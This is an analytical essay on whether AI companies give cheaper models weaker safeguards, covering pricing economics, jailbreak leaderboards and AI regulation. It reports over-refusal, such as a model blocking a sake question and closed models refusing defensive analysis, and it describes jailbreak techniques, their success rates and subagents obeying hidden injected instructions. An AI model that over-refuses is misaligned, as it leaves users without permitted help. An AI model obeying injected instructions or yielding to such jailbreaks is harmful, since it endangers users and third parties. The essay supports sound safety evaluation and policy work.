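Damaging the product pays if this share is lower for the customers who value the full version most. For example, airlines used to offer discounts to passengers who stayed over a Saturday night. This requirement was a nuisance for business travellers, who wanted to be home for the weekend, but hardly mattered to people on holiday. If all customers would lose the same percentage of the product's value, selling a damaged version doesn't pay.

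Protection against prompt injection could work like the Saturday night rule. Suppose an AI agent costs $5 to supply. A bank would pay $100 for it with protection but only $20 without, because a hijacked agent could lose the bank's money. A hobbyist would pay $30 with protection and $27 without. If the company removes the protection, the agent's value minus the supply cost falls from $95 to $15 for the bank, leaving 16%, and from $25 to $22 for the hobbyist, leaving 88%.

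If the company sells only the protected agent, its best price is $100, which earns it a $95 profit from the bank and nothing from the hobbyist. If it also sells an unprotected agent for $27, the hobbyist buys that one and the profit rises to $117. The bank won't switch, because the unprotected agent is worth only $20 to it. If the unprotected agent were priced at $26 instead, the hobbyist would gain a dollar too. Deneckere and McAfee point out that a damaged product can in this way leave the seller and all its customers at least as well off. But the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the sale, such as a friend whose private emails the hobbyist's hijacked agent sends to a stranger.

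By contrast, neither the bank nor the hobbyist would pay more for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, so removing it from the cheap version wouldn't push the bank towards the expensive one. Customers whose harmless questions it blocks might even pay to avoid it. The company would then be tempted to sell lighter filters as the premium feature, somewhat as X did when it kept Grok's image tools for subscribers. The only reasons to remove the filter from cheap products in particular would be to save money or to please customers it annoys.

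Even for prompt injection, there are reasons to doubt that AI companies keep their small models weak to sell more of their flagships. The seller needs market power, since a bank that wants a cheap and well-protected agent could otherwise buy one from a competitor. As McAfee notes, a competitive market would offer only the full version if damaging it saved no money. Customers also have to know that the cheap version is worse, so the company would have to publicise the weakness. Anthropic does publish its results, but they show that it made Haiku 5.5 far harder to trick than Haiku 4.5, which a company with this strategy wouldn't have done. Opus 5.5 is still harder to trick than Haiku 5.5, and whatever the reason for that gap, it may lead some careful customers to buy Opus.

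### Competition and the price of computing

Competition makes it harder to sell a deliberately damaged product, but it can give companies another reason to cut safety. In the margin example, suppose two companies sell the cheap model for $1, and one adds the safeguard and raises its price to $1.05. Customers can easily compare the prices, but few can test the protection. If enough of them leave, the company will drop the safeguard, even if both companies would have been happy to include it and charge the extra 5 cents as long as the other did too.

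Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a related problem, in which developers race to build a powerful new system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The model has two main equations:

*performance: p = B Xₚᵝ*

*safety: s = A Xₛᵅ ÷ pᶿ*

*Xₚ* and *Xₛ* are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing is. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing. The exponent θ determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable, and the researchers treat a high θ as a large safety tax.

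A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize only if there is no disaster. A disaster hurts every developer. In the main version of the model, each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability *s* ÷ (1 + *s*), so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The researchers used a computer to find the spending levels at which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

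When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. Below that threshold, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely. We can see why by setting α and β to 0.5, which makes the threshold 1, and doubling a developer's spending on both performance and safety.

| | Before doubling | After doubling, θ = 2 | After doubling, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
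| Safety, *s* | 9 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| Chance of causing no disaster | 90% | 86% | 91% |

When θ is 2, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. The developer could spend a larger share on safety, but would then be more likely to lose the race.

Nobody has measured θ for today's AI models. Jensen and colleagues mention Anthropic's 2022 experiments, in which helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size, as a sign that safety might keep up. They also expect θ to be low, or even negative, where customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

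They also find that if one developer gets computing cheaply enough, its rival can no longer compete, and the developer can afford to be very safe. But a moderate discount can increase the danger, because the rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and the developer with the discount may not spend enough extra on safety to make up for that. This can happen even when the discount goes to the more safety-conscious developer.

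The model has little direct bearing on pricing tiers. It assumes one race with one winner and a disaster that also hurts the developers, whereas many companies can sell chatbots at once, and a bad answer may harm just one user or a stranger. The researchers checked their claims by computer for a range of values but did not prove them. Still, their main result is a good reason not to assume that cheaper computing will lead to better protection, because companies may spend the savings on making their models more capable.

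### Reasons to protect cheap products anyway

A large developer has reason to protect even a product that earns very little, because misuse of one product can damage the reputation of the whole company. If someone planned an attack with the help of Haiku, customers and politicians would blame Anthropic, which could hurt sales of its more profitable models. A little-known company that hosts open models has much less incentive, because it has little reputation to lose and no flagship product to protect.

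Victims can also sue over a cheap or free product. They may find it hard to prove that a chatbot's answer caused the harm, so a company can't easily predict what it would have to pay. But a memo recommending that the company switch off a working filter to save 5 cents per million tokens would be very damaging evidence in court.

Running one system of safeguards for every model is often simpler than running several. For example, OpenAI put all three GPT-5.6 models behind the same basic two-stage monitor, and Anthropic reused older filters for Haiku 5.5. A separate, lighter system needs its own engineers and tests. If these cost $1 million a year, removing a safeguard that costs 5 cents per million tokens would save money only on a model that handles more than 20 trillion tokens a year. A popular small model may well handle more than that, so this reason to share safeguards is strongest for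 products with fewer users.

Filters are also getting cheaper, as Anthropic's redesigns showed. But their overhead falls only when they improve faster than the models they guard, because cheaper computing alone lowers the cost of the filter and the model together.

Business customers have reasons to demand some protections. A company that builds customer support on a small model could lose data or money if an attacker hijacks the model, so it may refuse to buy one that resists prompt injection poorly. The same company has much less reason to ask for a weapons filter, which protects other people and may block its own customers' requests. So the safeguards that protect other people depend mainly on reputation, liability and regulation.

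### Microsoft's security logs

Microsoft used to reserve some security logs for its business email service, which show who has opened which messages, for customers with a premium subscription. Intelligence Community News' *CISA and Microsoft expand logging access* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had found over several years that some of these premium logs were critical for detecting attacks.

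In May 2023, hackers based in China began breaking into email accounts at about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They forged the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in. The State Department noticed the attack a month later because it paid for the premium log (The Hacker News, 2024). Its staff had written a rule to look for suspicious activity in that log, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Several other organisations couldn't detect it.

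That July, Microsoft said it would give customers on its standard plan detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of log at no extra charge. It also doubled how long it kept them, to 180 days. SC Media attributes the decision to heavy criticism from security experts and lawmakers. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told The Record in a statement that her agency had been working with Microsoft on this for the past year. The breach therefore probably sped up a change the government already wanted. Even so, Microsoft didn't begin giving the logs to federal agencies more widely until seven months after the breach.

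This looks much like the versioning that Mussa and Rosen described. A government department under constant attack values detailed logs far more than a small business does, so charging for them persuades the department to buy the expensive plan. Storing logs also costs money, but Microsoft could give them away and keep them for longer, which suggests that cost wasn't the main obstacle. Microsoft still sells different levels of security. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*, premium customers get longer storage, faster access and automated analysis.

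Microsoft's price for the premium log also didn't reflect the log's benefit to other organisations. One customer used it to discover an attack on many others, so such attacks are harder to discover when fewer organisations have the log. AI companies have a similar reason to monitor their free products, since they can use what they learn from attacks there to protect everyone.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Logs don't stop an intruder, and the customer needs someone who can read them, while an AI filter usually works without the customer's help. The logs also mainly protected the customers who bought them. Microsoft was responding to angry, influential customers, and people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot may have much less influence. The charge for logs was also far from the only problem. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange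 Hack* (2024) reported the board's later conclusion that the breach was preventable and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

### Boeing's missing alert

Boeing's 737 MAX at first seems an even clearer case of safety as a paid extra. The plane has two sensors that measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. A warning called the AOA Disagree alert is meant to appear if their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was supposed to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional dial showing the angle. Fewer than one in five of the planes delivered before the first crash had the dial.

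A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee shows that Boeing hadn't planned this. In November 2014, Boeing told its software supplier *not* to link the alert to the dial. The following year, the supplier fixed a different fault by making the software check that the dial was displayed, which accidentally disabled the alert on planes without one. Boeing tested the fix, found that it solved the original fault and accepted it, apparently without noticing the side effect.

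Boeing's next actions are harder to excuse. The company discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the plane, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it as part of a planned software update. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and the manual it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a year later still described a working alert. By the time a Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert.

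Faulty readings from these sensors contributed to that crash and to a second in Ethiopia in March 2019. Neither plane had a working alert. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, maintained that the alert wasn't critical to safety. The Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. A working alert might also have exposed the faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane's previous flight. These are good reasons to think the alert would have helped, but not proof that it would have prevented either crash.

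Boeing sped up the repair after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA approved the new software in February 2019. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the regulator later required a working alert before the planes could fly again. In Microsoft's case, public pressure after an incident had been enough. The FAA also requires every plane to have the features in its approved design, so the 737 MAX needed the alert whether or not it was critical.

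The missing alert is evidence of how a company may respond once it finds that its cheaper products lack a protection. It isn't evidence that companies damage cheap products on purpose, because the omission was an accident. Boeing judged that the problem could wait, and its customers couldn't object because they didn't know about it. Similar accidents could happen in AI. For example, a filter might depend on a feature that a company runs only with its flagship, and a company that tested only the flagship wouldn't notice that the filter failed on its other products. But an AI company can usually update its own servers much faster than Boeing could get new software approved and installed, so it would have less excuse for waiting three years.

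### Evidence of motive

The Boeing case also shows the risk of guessing a company's motives from its product line. An outsider who knew only that the alert came with a paid option might reasonably have concluded that Boeing was charging for safety. The committee could rule that out because it had the supplier's records, the software problem reports and internal emails.

Outsiders have much less evidence about AI companies. In the system cards and announcements discussed so far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it weakened a cheap product's safeguards to save money. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since a company would be unlikely to publish such an admission. OpenAI comes closest when it acknowledges the cost of Astra's monitor, but it doesn't give this as the reason for leaving the monitor off Sol and Luna.

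Cost-cutting alone does not easily explain some decisions, such as OpenAI's use of activation classifiers on the mid-priced Terra and Anthropic's use of a weapons filter on Haiku 5.5.

Future releases could provide better evidence of whether cost or capability keeps activation classifiers off Luna. If the reason is cost, we would expect OpenAI to add them when they become cheaper to build, even if Luna's abilities stay the same. If the reason is capability, we would expect OpenAI to add them when Luna becomes more dangerous, even if the cost stays the same. But costs tend to fall and capabilities tend to rise with every release, so outsiders may still be unable to separate the two without internal records like those the committee obtained from Boeing.

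## Should every product meet the same minimum?

A safety floor is a minimum level of protection that every product must provide, whatever its price. It would make companies' motives matter less, because an inspector would only have to check the product. But the term can mean at least three things, and a product that meets one kind of floor can fail another.

### The same safeguards, the same score or the same risk

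A *measures floor* requires the same safeguards on every product, for instance the same weapons filter on Haiku 5.5 as on Opus 5.5. A *score floor* requires every product to reach the same result on a test and lets the company choose how. A *risk floor* limits the harm that people can still do with a product once all its safeguards are in place. We can write that remaining risk as:

*remaining risk = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × harm from each success*

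The table applies this to two models from one company. The numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Product | Harmful attempts | Chance of getting past | Harm from each success | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, strict filter | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small model, same filter | 10,000 | 1% | 5 | 500 |
| Small model, lighter filter | 10,000 | 2% | 5 | 1,000 |

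With identical filters, the flagship model carries twice the risk of the small model because it is much more useful to an attacker. If the company let twice as many attacks through on the small model, the two risks would be equal. Doing so would violate a minimum standard for safety measures, but not one for risk.

The result is different for harms that take no skill. If each success caused 5 units of harm on either model, the same filter would leave a risk of 50 on the flagship and 500 on the small model. The small model would need a filter ten times as strict to match the flagship's risk.

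Inspectors can check a measures floor fairly easily. A risk floor comes closest to what we care about, but outsiders don't know how many people attempt misuse, and nobody has a good estimate of the harm from each successful attempt.

Requiring a minimum score avoids those estimates. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index, launched in December, that could be used to set one. The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would score highest. The firm tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open models without any filters, so the scores reflect what a determined user of each would face.

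However, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* points out that a model may score well on safety only because it isn't capable of much. Its score is then no evidence that its safeguards would be good enough for a more capable model. If a company reused those safeguards in its next small model, they might no longer work well enough.

### Do attackers go to the weakest model?

Someone who wants help with an attack can try one chatbot after another. If an attacker tries *n* products once each, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past at least one is:

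*chance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Here *p₁* is the chance of getting past the first product's safeguards, and so on. Suppose three products each let the attacker through 1% of the time and a fourth does so 50% of the time. The attacker then has a 51.5% chance of getting past at least one. Halving the failure rate of the three strong products lowers this only to 50.7%, whereas cutting the weak product's rate to 1% lowers it to 3.9%.

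This is a good argument for a common minimum across companies, but it applies less well to small models. The product with the weakest safeguards helps an attacker only if its model is capable enough to be useful. Each failed attempt also gives a company a chance to notice the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from FAR.AI, describes attackers as racing to find a vulnerable model before they give up or get caught. But an attacker who moves between companies is harder to catch unless the companies share what they see.

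### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measured how much companies differ. For the July report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques reframe the harmful request, for example as a gap in a document for the model to complete. Others disguise the text or add a false claim of authority.

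Few of these techniques work alone, so the team combined them. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possibilities, and one experienced attacker put together another 500.

They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for specific technical information without giving a motive, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests in a field. If it worked on at least half, they tried 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak in that field.

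| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Experience helped the attacker a lot. About 77% of the expert's combinations worked against Grok in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones.

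The dollar figures are useful for comparing models but shouldn't be read as prices. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend on the method of calculation. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tests one combination at a time, confirms that it works reliably and stops at the first success. In the four fields where Grok had universal jailbreaks, that attacker would pay $102 to $206. For Gemini the range was $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay several times more. The models ranked in the same order under every method.

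The $14,000 is FAR.AI's estimate of the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak existed. It is based on a kind of statistical limit. If none of *n* random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that the share of all combinations that would work is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% when *n* is 1,000.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

The attacks were fairly easy ones. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust the attack to the model's responses because they cost more to run, but these are often the most effective against well-protected models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's success against GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards.

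When people labelled 600 of the answers, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Some research has found that jailbroken models give worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve.

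A company's overall result can hide large differences between subjects. None of the combinations was a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. The earlier Grok 4.3 had ten in biology. Grok 4.5 had none, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. These companies evidently know how to protect a model on one subject and haven't done so, or haven't managed to, on the others. One reason, according to Gleave, is that companies started with biology, partly because of their voluntary commitments. Another is that it is easier to say which questions are dangerous in biology than in chemistry.

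FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A model meets it if none of the known or easily found jailbreaks of these kinds reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. This is a modest score floor, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the standard relies only on defences that other developers already use. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but failing it is good evidence that a company has fallen behind its competitors. FAR.AI suggests that governments could refuse to buy models that fail, which would give companies a commercial reason to comply.

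The leaderboard compares developers, not product tiers. All four models were their developers' flagships, so a company could do well while selling a poorly protected small model. FAR.AI also ran most models at a high reasoning effort, which tends to make them harder to jailbreak, so a free plan that offers less reasoning could do worse with the same model.

The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which costs less than Fable 5, and found no universal jailbreak for it either. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of tiers, but Opus 4.8 had been a flagship shortly before, so we can infer little from it about models like Haiku.

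Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more of the range, reporting the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards on 54 models. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November 2026 that tested 24 models, attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, from OpenAI's mid-priced line (0.3%), and most often against an NVIDIA model (11.4%). In these examples, safeguards differ more between companies than between price tiers, so a minimum that applied only within each company would miss most of the problem.

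### The people who use cheap products

Cheap and free products reach the most people, so a small flaw in one can do a lot of damage. Suppose a flagship model and a small model each mishandle one conversation in 10,000. If the flagship has a million conversations and the small model has 100 million, the flagship mishandles 100 and the small model mishandles 10,000.

One reply is that each user faces the same risk, and a company shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard just because its product is popular. That is reasonable if the standard is a maximum failure rate. But the same safety spending can prevent more failures on a more popular product. If $1 million of extra training would halve either model's failure rate, it would prevent 50 bad conversations on the flagship, at $20,000 each, or 5,000 on the small model, at $200 each. A company with a fixed budget for such training should therefore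 spend it on the small model first.

A second argument for a minimum is fairness. People who can't afford a subscription shouldn't get a chatbot that handles a crisis worse or lets strangers steal their data. There is only weak evidence that they usually do, since some of Failure-First's comparisons favoured the free copy and others the paid one, but a minimum would help prevent it. The argument applies mainly to safeguards that protect users themselves, because a lighter weapons filter on a free product would mostly endanger other people.

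A minimum could also raise the price of cheap products or reduce how much people can use them. If it added 20% to the cost of a model at Haiku 5.5's price, and the company passed this on, a million input tokens would cost 12 cents instead of 10. Hardly anyone would stop using the model over that. A free product has no price to raise, so the company might cut the allowance instead, and 100 free messages would become 83. For many people, better protection in a crisis would be worth losing a sixth of their messages, but more refusals probably would not.

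### Small models inside larger systems

A flagship model can hand parts of a job to small "subagents", which is one of the uses Anthropic lists for Haiku 5.5. A single badly protected subagent can put the whole job at risk. Suppose a flagship sends 20 subagents to read one page each, and each page contains a hidden instruction that works 0.5% of the time, roughly the rate implied earlier for Haiku 5.5. The chance that at least one subagent obeys is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. Using a safer flagship would not reduce that chance.

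An agent system might still prevent damage when one of its subagents follows an attacker's instructions. If that subagent can only return a summary, it can't delete files or send emails, so the attacker would have to get an instruction into the summary that the flagship model also follows. Limiting what each subagent can do takes little computing and may help more than making the small model as robust as the large one. It therefore makes sense to apply the minimum score for agents to the whole system and to test it as customers will use it.

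Developers often build these systems from models made by several companies. No single company can test every arrangement, so developers still need to know how well each model resists prompt injection.

### Objections to a single minimum

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that less capable models can have lighter safeguards, which is also a sound objection to requiring the same minimum measures for every product. If a company had to put its flagship's broadest biology filter on a model that can't do advanced biology, the filter would annoy customers and prevent very little harm.

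The objection is weaker when the company has tested the small model less, or when the harm requires no skill. Capability also changes quickly. On four automated tests related to known chemical and biological weapons, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, which is from a more expensive line. A company that chose safeguards by a model's place in the product range, instead of testing each new version, would soon be using the wrong safeguards.

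Filters that are too broad also make a product worse for ordinary users. Gleave said he had asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker Opus model. On a product that handles a billion requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocked only 0.05% of them would block 500,000 a day.

In cybersecurity, over-refusal can make people less safe. According to The Cognitive Revolution, when OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had to use an open model because closed models refused to help with defensive analysis. Gleave also thinks a wide safety margin can't work in this field, because malicious and ordinary system software look so similar and much of AI companies' revenue comes from coding.

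A minimum standard can reduce over-refusal by covering only a few severe harms and by counting refusals of harmless requests as failures. Artificial Analysis does both. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. But a narrow standard would also leave out many of the everyday harms that cheap products are likely to cause.

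Small developers would find it harder to pay for the same safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement. If such work cost $5 million a year, it would take 25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. A demanding minimum could therefore leave the market to the largest companies, which might then face less pressure to keep prices low.

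A regulator can reduce this burden by providing shared tests and filters or by simplifying the paperwork. Exempting small companies from the minimum would be harder to defend, because an attacker can use a small company's model just as well as a large one's. If a small developer's model is too weak to be dangerous, the developer would already have less to do under a minimum based on risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that attackers can download an open model and run it without filters. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI report, found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Gleave said FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model. FAR.AI left open models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair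 standard for them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that open models did worst in tests of how models behave as agents.

Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open models, most of which come from China. A minimum for hosted products would still be worth having as long as closed models are more capable, because attackers would have to use weaker ones. It would do less to prevent serious attacks if open models came closer to closed ones. It would also protect people from harms that don't involve deliberate misuse, such as an agent obeying a hidden instruction.

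Developers can make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the text they first learn from, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Users then can't obtain the dangerous knowledge just by removing a filter. According to Gleave, the method hasn't become standard because developers are reluctant to interfere with the most expensive stage of training.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

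The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate content such as text and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", usually those whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

We can estimate which models that covers. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

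*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations. It would be a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. A model trained on the same text would need about 110 billion parameters to reach that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of Haiku and Luna, so outsiders can't tell from this formula whether either model reaches it.

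Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets a minimum based on risk. A company must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and add safeguards until the model's risk is within that level. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The chapter also encourages companies to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety.

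Small models can get much lighter treatment. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) gave the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has very little left to do for them.

The Code calls such a model "similarly safe or safer" and sets three conditions for each risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the smaller model to cause harm. The smaller model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the two models must have no known difference, including in their safeguards, likely to make the smaller one materially riskier.

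The last condition limits how far a company can cut the safeguards on a cheap product. It couldn't show that its flagship is safe behind a strong filter and then use that result to justify a weak filter on an equally capable model. It could still use a weaker filter on a smaller model if that model's lower capability made up for the difference.

Opus 5 would be a natural reference model for Haiku 5.5, since the two use the same weapons filters and Haiku scored lower on the four automated weapons tests. Anthropic would have to argue that Haiku's better RNA predictions were a minor increase, which is plausible because Haiku struggled to use them.

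The Code also lists the number of users among the sources of risk, and its definition of a model generally includes the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A company therefore can't assess only its premium version if millions of people use a free one.

Companies that modify someone else's model face fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Quantizing an open model takes a tiny fraction of that, even though it can remove most of the model's refusals. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model. So a developer that quantizes its own model keeps its existing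 duties, but a separate company hosting the same quantized copy may have none of a provider's duties.

The public learns least about the models that face lighter requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies needn't publish summaries of their safety reports for similarly safe models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a similar exception to the rule that outside experts must test a model. Both exceptions save money and effort when the company's judgement is right, but they make its mistakes harder for outsiders to notice.

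These duties began in August 2025. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them, and August 2027 as the deadline for models that were already on the market.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new or substantially changed model above the threshold.

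The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Whether it covers a model depends on the computing used for the original training run and any later training, but it has no rule for distillation. A small model distilled from a covered flagship could therefore fall outside the law, because the computing used to train the flagship probably wouldn't count towards the small model's total.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a large frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that would bring it closer to California's law, with a start date of January 1, 2027. Even the original clause would have missed models distilled for $5 million or less, and companies have every reason to make distillation cheaper.

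California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers products based on how people use them. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation, and excludes bots used only for customer service. Since January 2026, operators of covered chatbots have had to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

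The law is close to a measures floor and makes no exception for free products or small models, which is appropriate for a harm that takes no skill to cause. But the law requires a procedure, not a particular result, so two products could both comply even if one handles these conversations much better.

### Companies' own frameworks

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules apply to models based on their capability, regardless of how little compute their training took, which is why they cover Haiku 5.5 and Luna. Capability is a better trigger than training compute for distilled models, because a student model can learn dangerous skills from its teacher with little compute.

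The weakness is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Campos said that ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed threats from insiders from its standard for protecting models from theft. Anthropic said it did this because its view of the risk had changed. Campos thinks this may be partly true but suspects that the company also wasn't ready to meet the original standard. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain such changes.

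| Rules | Main trigger | Are small or distilled models covered? | Must companies disclose differences between tiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training compute, with capability and reach also considered | Yes above the threshold, with lighter duties if similarly safe | No public comparison required |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and company revenue | Only above 10²⁶ operations | No |
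| California SB 243 | How people use the product | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly training compute | The June 2025 bill covered some distilled models | No |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks | Capability | Yes, if tests show dangerous capabilities | Left to the company |

Requiring disclosure would be much cheaper than requiring a minimum. A company could publish one table showing, for each product and plan, which model answers, which filters run and which tests the company ran on that version. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of this voluntarily, but it is scattered among system cards, release notes and help pages. Companies might reasonably keep some filter details secret from attackers, but they could still say whether two products use the same filters.
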